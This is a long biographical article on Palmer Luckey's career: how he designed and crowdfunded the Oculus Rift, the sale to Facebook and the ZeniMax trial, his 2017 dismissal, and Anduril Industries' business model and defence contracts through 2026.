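# Palmer Luckey's career, from the Oculus Rift to Anduril Industries

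## Building and funding the Oculus Rift, 2009–2013

Palmer Luckey (born September 19, 1992) is an American hardware designer and businessman from Long Beach, California. In April 2012, at 19, he founded Oculus to sell a virtual reality headset of his own design, the Oculus Rift. Facebook bought the company in 2014 for about $2 billion, and Luckey left Facebook in March 2017. That June he and four partners founded Anduril Industries, which makes drones, sensors and other military equipment, and the software that directs them. Anduril took over the US Army's programme for soldiers' headsets in 2025.

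### What was wrong with the old headsets

A head-mounted display is a screen worn over the eyes. For virtual reality, it shows each eye its own image so the wearer sees depth, and it redraws both images as the head turns. Engineers had built such devices for decades, mostly for military training and research.

Luckey became interested in virtual reality headsets through computer games. He told Kotaku Australia that he had moved from bigger monitors to 3D monitors to several monitors at once, and that a headset seemed the obvious next purchase. He bought old ones, some at government auctions. In the "About" text he wrote for the Oculus website in April 2012 and reprinted in *10 Years of Oculus* (2022), he said he had 43 different models and believed this was the largest private collection in the world.

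Most of Luckey's headsets disappointed him. Their worst fault was a narrow field of view, the angle of the wearer's vision that the image fills. Fortune's *this kid wants to reinvent virtual reality* (2013) put the usual figure at 40 degrees, and Luckey compared one of his headsets to looking through a half-open door. The image also lagged behind the wearer's movements. If a head turns at 100 degrees a second and the picture arrives 50 milliseconds late, the scene is 5 degrees out of place, and a lag of that kind makes people sick. The headsets were heavy too. Luckey's best one weighed six pounds, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How Palmer Luckey Created Oculus Rift* (2014), and some systems had cost hundreds of thousands of dollars when new.

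Buying a Virtual Research V8, which had a 60-degree field of view, convinced Luckey to build his own headset. In Road to VR's *Q&A With Palmer Luckey, Creator of the Oculus Rift*, he called the V8 great but "nowhere near what I wanted", and he knew from specification sheets that few headsets on the market were better.

### How the Rift worked

Many of the old designs began with a very small display, which led to much of their weight and cost. A lens has to magnify the display until it fills the view. If the display sits at the lens's focal length *f*, a picture of width *w* fills an angle of roughly 2 × arctan(*w* / 2*f*). A display 15 millimetres wide can fill 90 degrees only if *f* is 7.5 millimetres. A lens that strong needs several pieces of glass to keep its image sharp and free of distortion. Luckey told Kotaku Australia that headsets designed this way were "completely doomed from the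 start".

Luckey began with a bigger display. Competition among phone makers had made small flat panels sharp and cheap, and one panel could serve both eyes, with half for each. The 7-inch panel in the first Rift that Oculus shipped is about 151 millimetres wide, or about 75 millimetres per eye. By the same formula, a 90-degree view needs a focal length of about 38 millimetres, close to that of an ordinary 7× magnifier, so one light, cheap lens per eye is enough.

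A simple magnifying lens enlarges the edges of a picture more than the middle, so the corners of a square stretch outward and its sides bow in. Older headsets corrected this with glass optics. Luckey used software instead, which added no weight to the headset and ran on the graphics card already in the customer's computer. The programmer Fabien Sanglard described the procedure in *Oculus Rift* (2012), before the first kits shipped. The game draws the scene from two slightly different points of view and holds both pictures in memory. A small program on the graphics card then squeezes the edges of each picture inward, by the inverse of the lens's distortion, and puts the results side by side on the panel. The two distortions cancel, so straight lines look straight.

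The last part was a fast motion sensor. The prototypes used a tracking chip from Hillcrest Labs that reported the head's direction 125 times a second, or 250 times with special firmware. Sanglard's code read the sensor continuously in a separate process, so the game could use the latest reading without waiting for it. For the shipped kits, Oculus built its own sensor with a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer, and Oculus' *Update on Developer Kit Technology, Shipping Details* (2012) gave its rate as up to 1,000 readings a second. The sensor tracked only the head's rotation, so the picture did not change when the wearer leaned forward.

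All this made the image less sharp. A panel of 1280 × 800 pixels gives each eye 640 pixels across, and a wide lens spreads them over a large field of view. The figures below are averages, since the lens leaves the pixels denser in the middle of the view than at the edge.

| Display | Pixels across, per eye | Width of view | Pixels per degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid Image MRG 2.2, an older wide-view headset | 240 | 84° | about 3 |
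| The Rift's panel behind a narrow-view lens | 640 | 40° | 16 |
| The Rift | 640 | about 90° | about 7 |
| A 1920 × 1080 panel in the same headset | 960 | about 90° | about 11 |
| Sharp human sight | 5,400 | 90° | about 60 |

At 7 pixels per degree the wearer can see the dark gaps between pixels, which users called the screen-door effect. Luckey was betting that players would put up with it for the sake of the width. He told GamesIndustry.biz, in *Oculus Rift and the Virtual Reality Revolution*, that the image covered four to six times the area of most other headsets' images, because it was taller as well as wider. That fits the numbers: 90 degrees is 2.25 times 40, and the square of 2.25 is about 5. (The 110 degrees in much of the publicity was the diagonal.)

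Luckey was not the first to find a wide, low-resolution picture more convincing than a narrow, sharp one. A hobbyist who bought the MRG 2.2 headset on eBay for about $150 reviewed it on Mellott's VR Page (2003) and rated its field of view the best he had tried, despite the resolution.

### From the garage to a university lab

Luckey's mother homeschooled him, and he spent his free time working on electronics in half of the family garage. His hobby was rebuilding old game consoles as portable machines, and by his own account he started a web forum for it, ModRetro, at 15. The forum's co-founder later became an engineer at Oculus. Luckey repaired and resold broken iPhones to pay for headsets and parts.

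Luckey began building headsets in 2009, at 16, and finished PR1, the first he numbered, at 17. It started as an upgrade of the MRG 2.2 with a sharper display. He posted about it and its successors as PalmerTech on MTBS3D ("Meant to be Seen"), a forum for 3D display enthusiasts. For PR2, he used off-the-shelf parts to copy the LEEP lenses, a wide-angle design used in earlier virtual reality equipment. In a post that survives in XVRWiki's *Palmer Luckey*, he gave PR2's field of view as 120 degrees and called the design rushed and flawed. PR4 was wireless. PR5 tiled several displays together for a field of view of about 270 degrees. The sixth design was much simpler than PR5, and Luckey named it the Rift.

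In 2011 he also took a part-time job at the Mixed Reality Lab of the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies, which did research for the US Army. Mark Bolas, who ran the lab, had worked with a partner between 2004 and 2007 to build the Wide5, a headset with a field of view of over 150 degrees. David Nelson, then the lab's project manager, recalls in *A University in Every Garage* (2024) that the headset cost close to $50,000 to make and its tracking system cost twice that. Early in 2011 an Army official told the lab that virtual reality would die unless somebody brought the cost down.

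The lab's solution was much like Luckey's. Bolas mounted lenses over two iPhones. The staff then made foam viewers that held a single phone, and built what they called "Franken-viewers" from flat panels and wide-angle lenses. Bolas eventually found a cheap 7× lens that gave a 90-degree view when turned backwards and paired with correcting software. Thai Phan and Evan Suma wrote such software for the lab, which in 2012 published its designs for anyone to use. Luckey helped to glue viewers together and sorted through tubs of old hardware. In *Turning Soldiers into Superheroes*, his post on Anduril's takeover of the Army headset programme, he later wrote that he also did "a tiny bit of work" on BRAVEMIND, an Army project that treats traumatised veterans with virtual reality.

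People disagree about how much of the Rift came out of this lab. David Krum, one of its researchers, wrote in a comment under Hesh's *Oculus-Alike* (2013), a post on the news site Slashdot, that the Rift "was spun out of" open-source designs that Luckey had worked on there. The virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier went further, telling Forbes, "Without Mark, there would be no Oculus." The lab's parent institute repeated his remark in *Forbes Covers Pioneering, Open-Source Innovations of Mark Bolas* (2015). In Business Insider's *How A 20-Year-Old College Dropout Raised $18 Million*, Luckey says he arrived at the university with prototypes "very similar to the final design".

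The dates support part of each account. Luckey built PR1 before he took the job, so he did arrive with a wide-view headset of his own. But the Wide5 let its lenses distort the picture and corrected for the distortion years before he built anything, so that idea was not his. It is harder to establish exactly what he took from the lab, because the accounts come from the two interested sides and mostly date from after the Rift became famous.

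In *Memories of Palmer Luckey at MxR (and where we're heading next)* (2024), Nelson writes that the Rift could not have happened without both Luckey's energy and conviction and the decades of research before him. That seems a fair division of the credit. Luckey acknowledged the earlier work at the time, telling Colin Campbell for *The little VR headset that could* (2012) that "technology has cracked the code" and that somebody only had to bring the pieces together. He also told GamesIndustry.biz that every component of the prototype had been on sale since late 2008. Other people could therefore have built it, but the established firms were selling to armies and laboratories, and hardly anyone was trying to make a headset for gamers at a few hundred dollars.

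### Carmack's demonstration

Luckey announced the Rift on MTBS3D in the spring of 2012, as an open-source headset that he would fund through the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. One citation wrongly dates this post to August 21, 2009. Luckey writes in *10 Years of Oculus* that he settled on the company's name, registered the website and told the forums within hours of each other, and the website's first text is dated April 15, 2012. The thread's number on the forum is also higher than those of the PR1 and PR2 threads. Road to VR (2012) reported at the start of June that the campaign was about to open.

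Early in 2012, John Carmack, co-founder of the games company id Software and co-creator of *Doom*, came across Luckey's posts while doing his own research into virtual reality. He asked to buy a prototype, and Luckey sent him one for free. Carmack adapted a new edition of *Doom 3* to run on it and showed it to journalists in June at E3, the games industry's annual trade show in Los Angeles. He called it "the best VR demo probably the world has ever seen". Luckey was at a display conference in Boston at the time and learned of the demonstration from a friend's text message.

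Some reporters mistakenly credited Carmack with inventing the headset, which annoyed Luckey. GamesIndustry.biz overcorrected when it wrote that Carmack had simply stumbled across some forum posts. Carmack had supplied working software, which a headset needs before anyone can judge it, and had asked Hillcrest Labs for the faster firmware. His reputation also drew press attention to a device by an unknown teenager. ZeniMax, which owned id Software, later claimed in court that the technology was largely its own.

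### The company and the Kickstarter campaign

Luckey left the lab in June 2012 and dropped out of California State University, Long Beach, where he had been studying journalism. He had formally founded Oculus alone, and he did the tax forms himself. Brendan Iribe, Michael Antonov and Nate Mitchell, all from the games industry, joined him within weeks of E3. They agreed to go into business with him before they had tried the headset, although this risked a deal with another company that might have been worth millions to them. According to Smithsonian magazine, the first test took place in a Long Beach hotel room on July 4. Luckey arrived late, in flip-flops, with a tray of tangled cables and a black box covered in tape, and the headset worked.

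Iribe joined before the campaign had finished raising its money. Some accounts say he joined afterward, but the hotel meeting rules that out, as does the company's launch announcement of August 1, which already lists veterans of his former employers among the founders. Iribe became chief executive and Antonov chief software architect, and they took over most of the business side so that Luckey could work on the headset. Jack McCauley, who had designed and manufactured the controllers for the game *Guitar Hero*, became lead engineer and dealt with the factory in China. Luckey told PC Gamer, in *Oculus Rift creator Palmer Luckey on the future of VR*, that he could not have done that part himself.

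The new partners also changed the offer. In June Luckey had planned a do-it-yourself kit for enthusiasts at about $500, and in July the target was still $499, according to Senior's *Carmack VR headset Kickstarter kicking off soon*. When the campaign opened on August 1, Oculus (2012) promised a development kit for $300, which included an early headset for software makers, the programming tools and a copy of the adapted *Doom 3*. The heads of Valve and Unity, two important games companies, gave endorsements for the launch.

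The crowdfunding goal was $250,000, the price of about 830 kits. Luckey had talked his team down to that figure, and said he would have considered the Rift a success if it had barely reached the goal. Cooper Hewitt, the design museum, records that 2,750 people pledged $670,000 in the first 24 hours and that pledges reached a million dollars within three days. The campaign raised $2,437,429 from more than 9,000 backers.

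Most of this money was advance payment for hardware. Oculus had to build about 7,500 kits, which at $300 each account for some $2.25 million of the total. The backers got no shares in the company. Besides cash to pay a factory, Oculus gained proof that thousands of people wanted the device, many of them developers who might write games for it.

The Rift's success delayed its shipment. In an August 2012 blog post, *QuakeCon Recap and Rift News*, Oculus said it planned to ship before the end of the year and refused to improve the specifications for fear of delay. But the prototypes used a 5.6-inch panel that was going out of production. Luckey had a quote for 5,000 panels, more than he thought he could ever need. When he asked for 10,000, the supplier told him only about 5,000 were left.

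Oculus tested every panel between 5.5 and 7 inches that it could buy and chose a 7-inch one. It weighed about 30 grams more than the panel it replaced, but it had better contrast and its pixels switched faster, which reduced blur when the wearer turned. The change required new lenses and a new control box. Luckey maintained that Oculus could still have shipped in December if the factory's first samples had not shown obvious flaws. In late November Oculus moved the shipping date to March 2013 and told its backers that just making the steel moulds for the plastic shell took 50 to 70 days.

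The kit, later called DK1, began shipping at the end of March 2013. Mangalindan (2013) reported in *Oculus Rift* that deliveries to more than 10,000 developers were under way by late May. This number exceeded the Kickstarter orders because Oculus had kept selling the kit on its website. The main complaint was the coarse picture. Michael Abrash, a programmer at Valve, had already argued that even a 1920 × 1080 panel was too coarse for a 90-degree view. Luckey mostly agreed and promised double the resolution within a year. Oculus showed a prototype with a 1920 × 1080 panel at E3 that June.

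A consumer headset needed more money than a crowdfunding campaign could bring in, and in 2013 Oculus raised another $16 million from investors. Luckey told Business Insider that the company would spend the money on hiring and the consumer product. In November Carmack left id Software to work for Oculus full time.

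## The sale to Facebook and the departure, 2014–2017

In December 2013, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $75 million investment in Oculus. On March 25, 2014, before it had released a consumer headset, Oculus agreed to sell itself to Facebook.

### What Facebook paid

Facebook (2014) announced that it would buy Oculus for "approximately $2 billion", made up of $400 million in cash and 23.1 million Facebook shares. It valued the shares at $69.35 each, their average closing price over 20 trading days. It also promised up to $300 million more if Oculus met certain targets, and press reports that include this sum give the price as $2.3 billion.

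The $3 billion figure comes from Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who testified in January 2017 in a lawsuit over the Rift's technology. UploadVR's *Read Everything Mark Zuckerberg Said In ZeniMax v. Oculus Trial* quotes him as adding "I think, $700 million for ongoing retention for key folks".

| Part of the deal | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $400 million | $0.4 billion |
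| Facebook shares | $1.6 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Payments if Oculus met its targets | up to $300 million | $2.3 billion |
| Payments to keep key staff | about $700 million | $3.0 billion |

Facebook offered roughly $2 billion for Oculus itself and expected to spend closer to $3 billion in all. According to UploadVR's *The Oculus Acquisition May Cost Facebook $3 Billion, Not $2.3 Billion*, the retention money was probably in shares that staff would receive over several years. Oculus had only about 100 employees and contractors at the time.

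Facebook's annual report for 2014 has another figure, $1.853 billion. The accountants treated $297 million of the original $2 billion as staff pay, mostly because the recipients had to keep working at the company to get it. They also subtracted the $20 million in cash that Oculus held and added $169 million, their estimate of the target payments' value. The deal closed in July 2014.

Zuckerberg testified that Oculus had first wanted $4 billion, The Gazette reported. He also said the two sides did the deal over a weekend, according to Fortune (2017).

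### Why they did the deal, and who objected

Zuckerberg wanted Facebook to have its own computing platform. Its users mostly reached it through phones running Apple's or Google's software, and he complained in court that those closed systems had stopped Facebook from building some of the products it wanted, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Defends Oculus in Court Against VR Rival*. He thought virtual reality might be the next platform after the phone. He had met the Oculus team twice, and the much sharper demonstration at the second meeting convinced him that good virtual reality was possible within five years. UploadVR reported that he also told the court he would not have closed the deal unless key people, including John Carmack, had joined.

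Oculus wanted money and a partner that would leave it free to build its own platform. Brendan Iribe, its chief executive, said in PC Gamer's *Oculus boss explains why a deal with Sony or Microsoft was never* that Microsoft and Sony would have tied the Rift to their existing platforms. He ruled out Google because he doubted its leaders would give Oculus much of their time. Luckey wrote on Reddit that he had been sceptical when Facebook first approached. In the post, which Business Insider's *Oculus Founder* reprinted in full, he said the sale would bring a better Rift sooner and "with fewer compromises". He had some reason to want a richer owner, since the panel shortage had delayed the first kits.

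Many of the Kickstarter backers were furious. They held no shares, so they got nothing from the sale. Markus Persson, the creator of *Minecraft*, had pledged $10,000, and Salon (2014) quoted his complaint that he had not done so "to build value for a Facebook acquisition". GameSpot's *Oculus Rift Kickstarter backers rage against Facebook sale* described many similar comments on the campaign's page. Luckey said that Oculus staff were getting death threats and that their families were getting harassing phone calls, according to IBTimes UK's *Oculus Rift Inventor Palmer Luckey Receives Death Threats Over Facebook Deal*.

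Luckey spent the days after the announcement answering critics on Reddit. Time magazine collected his promises, including one that nobody would need a Facebook account to use the Rift. Facebook broke that promise in October 2020, more than three years after he left, when it began requiring new users of its headsets to have Facebook accounts. It dropped the requirement in 2022.

### Up to the consumer Rift

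After the sale, Luckey led the team that designed Oculus Touch, a pair of hand-held controllers, and worked with game developers. He was also involved in a dispute over whether the Oculus store should support other companies' headsets. Valve, which had endorsed the Kickstarter campaign, was now backing a competing headset, the HTC Vive, and wanted developers to use its own software layer, OpenVR. Luckey gives Oculus's side of the dispute in Voices of VR's *Palmer Luckey on Past, Present, & Future of XR* (2023), saying the company refused to build on OpenVR because a competitor controlled it and kept the source code closed. Oculus instead helped to start OpenXR, a shared standard that the industry later adopted.

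Oculus released the consumer Rift, which had to be connected to a PC, on March 28, 2016. Earlier that month, Luckey was still keeping some distance from Facebook's main business, telling Kokalitcheva (2016) that "Facebook the social networking tool as it exists today" was not necessarily the future of virtual reality.

### ZeniMax v. Oculus

ZeniMax Media, id Software's owner, sued in May 2014, two months after Facebook announced the purchase. The defendants were Oculus, Facebook, Luckey, Iribe and Carmack. Luckey had signed a non-disclosure agreement with ZeniMax before Oculus existed as a company, and Carmack worked for ZeniMax when he adapted *Doom 3* to the prototype. ZeniMax argued that Luckey could not have made a viable headset without its code and expertise. Five senior employees had also left ZeniMax for Oculus in February 2014, according to IPWatchdog's *Texas jury awards $500 million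 in copyright and trade secret case* (2017).

ZeniMax claimed seven techniques as trade secrets, including correcting the lens's distortion in software. Another was predictive tracking, which estimates where the head will be when the picture reaches the screen. A third was "time warping", which shifts a finished picture at the last moment to match the latest head-tracking reading.

The trial took place in Dallas in January 2017 and lasted three weeks. ZeniMax wanted at least the $2 billion purchase price, and its lawyers told the jury about "one of the biggest technology heists ever", according to Law360's *Facebook Faces $2B Trial Over Virtual Reality Software* (2017). Zuckerberg replied that Oculus had built its products on its own technology. Luckey testified that he had used ZeniMax's program to demonstrate the headset to investors, but had not taken the source code.

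On February 1 the jury awarded ZeniMax $500 million. Many reports called this damages for theft or for copyright infringement, but copyright accounted for only a tenth of it. The lawyers Hooper and Sommer, in *Verdict Analysis*, went through the jury's answers count by count:

| Claim | What the jury found | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets | Not proved against anyone | $0 |
| Copyright infringement | Oculus copied ZeniMax's code | $50 million from Oculus |
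| Breach of the non-disclosure agreement | Oculus and Luckey both broke it | $200 million from Oculus, $0 from Luckey |
| Interference with that agreement | Not proved against Facebook | $0 |
| Unfair competition | Not proved against Oculus or Facebook | $0 |
| Conversion (taking another's property) | Carmack took documents and code | None listed |
| Trademark infringement | Oculus and Iribe did it, Luckey did not | $0 |
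| False designation of origin | Oculus, Iribe and Luckey all did it | $50 million from Oculus, $150 million from Iribe, $50 million from Luckey |

The jury could reject the trade secrets claim and still find copying, because copyright protects the program as written, not the method behind it. David Dobkin, a Princeton computer scientist, had compared the two sides' programs part by part for ZeniMax and told the jury he was "absolutely certain" that Oculus had copied. The trade secrets finding does not mean that Oculus invented the seven techniques, because ZeniMax had to prove that each was a secret, that the defendants got it improperly and used it commercially, and that ZeniMax suffered as a result. Failure to prove any of these points was enough to defeat the claim.

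Oculus argued that it had never signed a non-disclosure agreement, but the jury decided that the company had taken over Luckey's business along with his obligations. Luckey owed nothing for his breach because the jury accepted his defence that ZeniMax had waited too long to bring the claim.

The $50 million in damages against Luckey was therefore entirely for false designation of origin, or misleading people about who made or backs a product. Oculus had used ZeniMax's trademarks in promotional material without permission. The award was a surprise because the lawyers had given the issue little attention at trial, according to Skadden's *Behind the $500M Curtain* (2017), an article about ZeniMax's law firm.

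Judge Ed Kinkeade of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas threw out all $250 million of the false designation awards on June 27, 2018. He wrote in *Zenimax Media Inc et al v. Oculus VR Inc et al* (2018) that ZeniMax had offered no evidence of any loss from the use of its trademarks. Its damages expert had valued only the alleged trade secrets. ZeniMax pointed to the $2 billion that Facebook paid, but almost two years of investment and engineering separated the Kickstarter video from the sale. No one had shown how much of the campaign's $2.4 million came from the trademarks, which were a minor part of a video that also featured Valve, Unity and others. The law professor Tushnet (2018), in *False designation damages require proximate cause, dooming $250 million jury award*, suggests that ZeniMax was really arguing about who deserved credit for the technology, which this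 part of trademark law does not cover.

ZeniMax had also asked Kinkeade to hold Luckey liable for breaking the agreement and to order a new trial on damages. The judge refused, so Luckey no longer owed anything. Oculus still owed $250 million, plus $54 million in interest according to TechRadar's *Oculus Rift sales will continue as $500 million in lawsuit damages cut*. Kinkeade also refused to ban sales of the Rift. Facebook said it would appeal the rest, Courthouse News reported, but the two sides settled in December 2018 and did not disclose the terms.

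### The donation to Nimble America

On September 22, 2016, six months after the consumer Rift's release, The Daily Beast reported that Luckey was secretly funding Nimble America, a group that supported Donald Trump for president and talked of promoting him with internet memes. Most accounts say he donated $10,000. Blake Harris, who had been researching a book on Oculus with the company's cooperation, put the amount at just under that, and Luckey told *60 Minutes* in 2025 that it was $9,000.

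At the time of the gift, according to Harris, Nimble America had done nothing except put up one billboard near Pittsburgh, which showed Hillary Clinton with the words "Too Big to Jail". Other sites picked up the story under headlines about racist memes, but Harris found no evidence that Luckey had paid for any such memes. Besides giving his own money, Luckey had offered to match other people's donations for 48 hours, in an appeal to Trump's supporters on Reddit.

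Several developers protested. Scruta Games said it would drop support for Oculus unless Luckey stepped down. Tomorrow Today Labs said it would not support the Touch controllers while he worked at Oculus, but later changed its mind. Luckey apologised on Facebook for harming the image of Oculus and its partners. He said that he had acted on his own behalf and that he planned to vote for Gary Johnson, the Libertarian candidate.

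Facebook then put him on leave. He was a defendant in the ZeniMax case and testified in January, while still an employee. On March 30, 2017, about two months after the verdict, news broke that he had left the company, and neither side gave a reason.

### Why he left

Facebook fired Luckey. Grind and Hagey (2018) reported the firing in November in the Wall Street Journal article *Why did Facebook fire a top executive?*, citing people familiar with the matter. Luckey has since said himself that he was fired, but the reason is disputed.

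At a Senate hearing in April 2018, Senator Ted Cruz asked Zuckerberg why Facebook had fired Luckey. Zuckerberg called it a personnel matter but added, "I can commit that it was not because of a political view," according to Time. He gave no reason for the firing, and his denial leaves open the possibility that Facebook fired Luckey over the trouble his views caused rather than the views themselves.

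After the Journal's report, Facebook went further in its denials, saying "unequivocally" that Luckey's political views had not caused his departure. Andrew Bosworth, then in charge of its virtual reality work, wrote that politics had "nothing to do with" it. Neither statement is strong evidence of why Luckey left. California law protects employees' political activity, so Facebook had good reason to deny a political motive whether or not it had one, a point Luckey makes himself. Bosworth also did not take over the Oculus division until four months after Luckey left it.

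The internal emails are harder for Facebook to explain. Grind and Hagey report, citing emails and people familiar with the conversations, that Zuckerberg and other executives pressed Luckey in the autumn of 2016 to publicly support Johnson, although he had supported Trump for years. According to Quartz's summary of the Journal's report, messages from Paul Grewal, Facebook's deputy general counsel, to Luckey's lawyer indicate that Zuckerberg drafted the apology himself. If these reports are accurate, the apology is poor evidence of what Luckey thought, and his superiors did care which candidate he supported in public. But the reported emails concern how Facebook handled the scandal, months before it dismissed him. As Engadget (2018) cautioned, they do not prove that Facebook fired him for his ideology.

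The technology journalist Steven J. Vaughan-Nichols argued instead that Facebook fired Luckey because he had just cost it a $500 million lawsuit. Slashdot's *The Real Reason Palmer Luckey Was Fired From Facebook* summarises his argument. The verdict came shortly before the firing, but it does not explain Luckey's leave, which had begun months before the trial. The jury also found that Carmack had taken ZeniMax's documents and code, yet he stayed on as chief technology officer until 2019. The verdict may have made Luckey easier to dismiss, or Facebook may have waited until it no longer needed him as a witness.

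Luckey says Facebook officially fired him for "no reason at all", which California allows. He told Voices of VR that an internal investigation had found no breach of company policy, and that it was "ludicrous" to think politics had played no part. He is an interested party, and a non-disclosure agreement limits what he can say. Facebook has not published the investigation, so his description of it is uncorroborated.

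The donation and the anger over it were very probably the main cause of Luckey's departure. Nothing else on record explains both his leave and the pressure on him to endorse another candidate. It is unclear whether Zuckerberg objected to Luckey's politics or only to the damage to Oculus. The distinction might have made little difference in court because, as Luckey describes the law, a firing is illegal if political activity plays any part in it.

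Luckey's lawyer used that argument to negotiate a payout of at least $100 million, according to The Daily Beast's summary of the Journal's report. The sum suggests that Facebook took the threat of a lawsuit seriously, but it is not an admission. Much of it was stock and bonuses from the sale of Oculus that Luckey would have received by July 2019 if he had stayed. Facebook paid these early and added some cash. The Journal put his total proceeds from the sale at about $600 million. Luckey, who has since reconciled with the company's leaders, said he was paid "an enormous amount of money" to keep quiet, and that without it he could not have started Anduril nearly as effectively.

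## Anduril: founders, business model and growth, 2017–2026

In June 2014, almost three years before Facebook dismissed him, Luckey met Trae Stephens, one of his future partners in Anduril, at a retreat in British Columbia. The host was Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that employed Stephens and had invested early in Oculus. Both men thought new technology companies should sell to the military, which hardly any did. Arena Magazine traces their idea to Stark Industries, the fictional arms maker in *Iron Man*. Their company would develop its own products and sell them off the shelf.

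Luckey and his co-founders incorporated Anduril Industries on April 20, 2017, three weeks after news broke that he had left Facebook, and began work in June. Founders Fund supplied the first outside money.

### The five founders

Stephens knew both investors and Washington. He had worked in US intelligence and then at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, and he led the Defense Department side of Donald Trump's presidential transition in late 2016. He is now Anduril's executive chairman. Matt Grimm, another Palantir veteran, became chief operating officer. Joe Chen came from Oculus, according to Built In's *Anduril’s AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever*. Contrary Research notes that all five founders were still with the company in April 2026.

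The fifth is Brian Schimpf, who has been chief executive from the start, although the press often gives Luckey that title. Schimpf had spent a decade at Palantir, where he was director of engineering. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Inside Anduril* that Grimm recruited him by promising that the other founders would defer to him. Stephens wanted an engineer in charge because good engineers prefer to work for one. Luckey says Schimpf was the only candidate. He also says reporters leave out Schimpf, a Democrat who raised money for Joe Biden, because he complicates the story they like about Luckey as a fired Trump supporter.

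Luckey brought his name, money from the Oculus sale and a design approach he had used for the Rift, which combined cheap parts with software that made up for their faults. He wanted to build military equipment the same way. He is also the company's main spokesman and presents its new products. In August 2025 he travelled to Taiwan to deliver its first batch of Anduril drones. In Washington, Garfinkle writes, he generally deals with the Republicans and Schimpf with the Democrats. Luckey told Bloomberg that he pays himself a salary of $100,000, while TechCrunch put his compensation at $10.9 million in about 2021. Fortune (2026) gives both figures without reconciling them, but they are compatible if most of his pay came in shares.

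### Who pays when a weapon fails

The Pentagon often specifies a weapon and hires a contractor to develop it. Under a cost-plus contract, it reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee, typically 7% to 9% according to Sacra's *Anduril Productizes Defense Systems*. US law forbids a fee that rises automatically with spending, so the two sides normally set it in advance from the estimated cost. Suppose they expect a drone to cost $100 million to develop and agree on a fee of $8 million. If the work costs $150 million instead, the government pays $158 million and the contractor still earns its $8 million.

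Anduril decides for itself what to build. It pays for design and testing with investors' money, shows customers a working product and sells it at a fixed price. For example, if it spent $100 million developing a drone that costs $200,000 to make and sells for $300,000, it would have to sell 1,000 drones to get its money back. It would lose $90 million if it sold 100 and make $400 million if it sold 5,000.

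| What goes wrong | Cost-plus contract | Anduril's model |
|---|---|---|
| Development runs over budget | The government pays | Investors pay |
| The military does not want the result | The government has already paid | Investors lose their money |
| Each unit costs more to make than planned | The government pays, if production is also cost-plus | Anduril earns less, or sells at a loss |
| The weapon fails in combat | Soldiers are in danger | Soldiers are in danger |

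Luckey calls Anduril a "defense product company" rather than a contractor because a contractor gets paid whether or not its product succeeds. Under his model, a company sells at a fixed price and keeps whatever it saves, so it has good reason to work fast and cheaply. Anduril says it can deliver in two years what would take an established contractor five. However, the government sees less of the seller's costs under a fixed price, so it can overpay when there is no rival product.

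Anduril has not taken on all the risk itself, however. It acquired several of its best-known products by buying the companies developing them. Altius, a tube-launched drone, came from Area-I, which Anduril bought in 2021. Area-I had relied largely on government contracts, so taxpayers had already paid for some of the early work. In 2024, the Air Force also paid Anduril and four other companies to develop drone aircraft.

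The model can fail if orders come late or in small numbers, because Anduril has to spend heavily before it gets them. Garfinkle reports that its new factories could take decades to pay for themselves and that the company is far from profitable. It also depends on very few buyers. Critics cited by Semafor say its market is limited to the US government and its allies. Schimpf answers that the Pentagon is many separate customers, but in February 2026 he told his own staff, "We have just outrageously concentrated business." Steve Blank of Stanford University thinks that if Anduril fails, it will be because rivals have better lobbyists, not because its technology is bad.

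### From border towers to aircraft

Anduril's first product was the Sentry, a solar-powered surveillance tower that Schimpf and a handful of engineers built in the California desert in the summer of 2017. Each tower carries radar and cameras, and its software detects people and vehicles so that nobody has to watch the screens all day. The team demonstrated it to the Department of Homeland Security that September, and the towers became the company's first sale. In 2020 US Customs and Border Protection signed contracts worth $25 million and $36 million, and planned to have 200 towers by 2022.

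The towers' software grew into Lattice, which combines readings from many sensors into a single picture of an area and lets people direct drones and other machines. Lattice also accepts data from other companies' equipment. A military that already runs Lattice can add another Anduril product with less work, which makes the software commercially valuable to Anduril.

The company's first military contract, with the Marine Corps, was worth $12.5 million, according to an early employee interviewed in Sacra's *Scott Sanders, chief growth officer at Forterra*. Defence against drones soon became a large part of the business. Anduril's engineers thought up the Anvil, a small drone that rams other drones, over a weekend. They then built a prototype and sent the Pentagon a video, and the military ordered a few for testing.

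Reports of Anduril's contracts often exaggerate its income because they quote the ceiling, the most a government may spend. In 2020 the Air Force included Anduril among more than 50 companies that could compete for work on a new battle-management network. It set a ceiling of $950 million and guaranteed none of them any orders. Many accounts describe this as a $967 million contract for Anduril, a figure that probably comes from a deal made in January 2022, when US Special Operations Command hired Anduril alone to run its counter-drone work, with a ceiling of about that amount.

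Later contracts were much larger. The Marine Corps signed a ten-year counter-drone contract worth $642 million, according to NAM's *How Anduril Is Transforming Defense Technology*. In March 2026 the Army agreed to an expanded deal worth up to $20 billion over ten years, Anduril's largest. Mathews (2026), in *A turning point at the Pentagon*, sees it as the moment when the military went beyond small trials with start-ups. The Army is not obliged to spend the full amount, but if it does, it will pay Anduril an average of $2 billion a year, nearly as much as the company's total revenue in 2025.

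The Air Force programme may matter more to Anduril's standing, because there it beat the established aircraft makers. The Air Force wants drones that fly with crewed fighters, and in April 2024 it chose Anduril and General Atomics over Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to develop them. Anduril acquired the design for its entry, the Fury, when it bought Blue Force Technologies in 2023. The Fury made its first test flight in October 2025, and the company stressed how much of the flying was automatic (Losey, 2025, *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*). Anduril and General Atomics both won production contracts in June 2026. Six other companies will compete to develop the autonomy software (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). By September the Fury had flown alongside F-35 fighters, but Anduril was still working toward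 a demonstration in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft operate as a team (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*).

Anduril entered undersea work by buying Dive Technologies in 2022. It now has a long-term contract with the Royal Australian Navy for the Ghost Shark, an uncrewed submarine.

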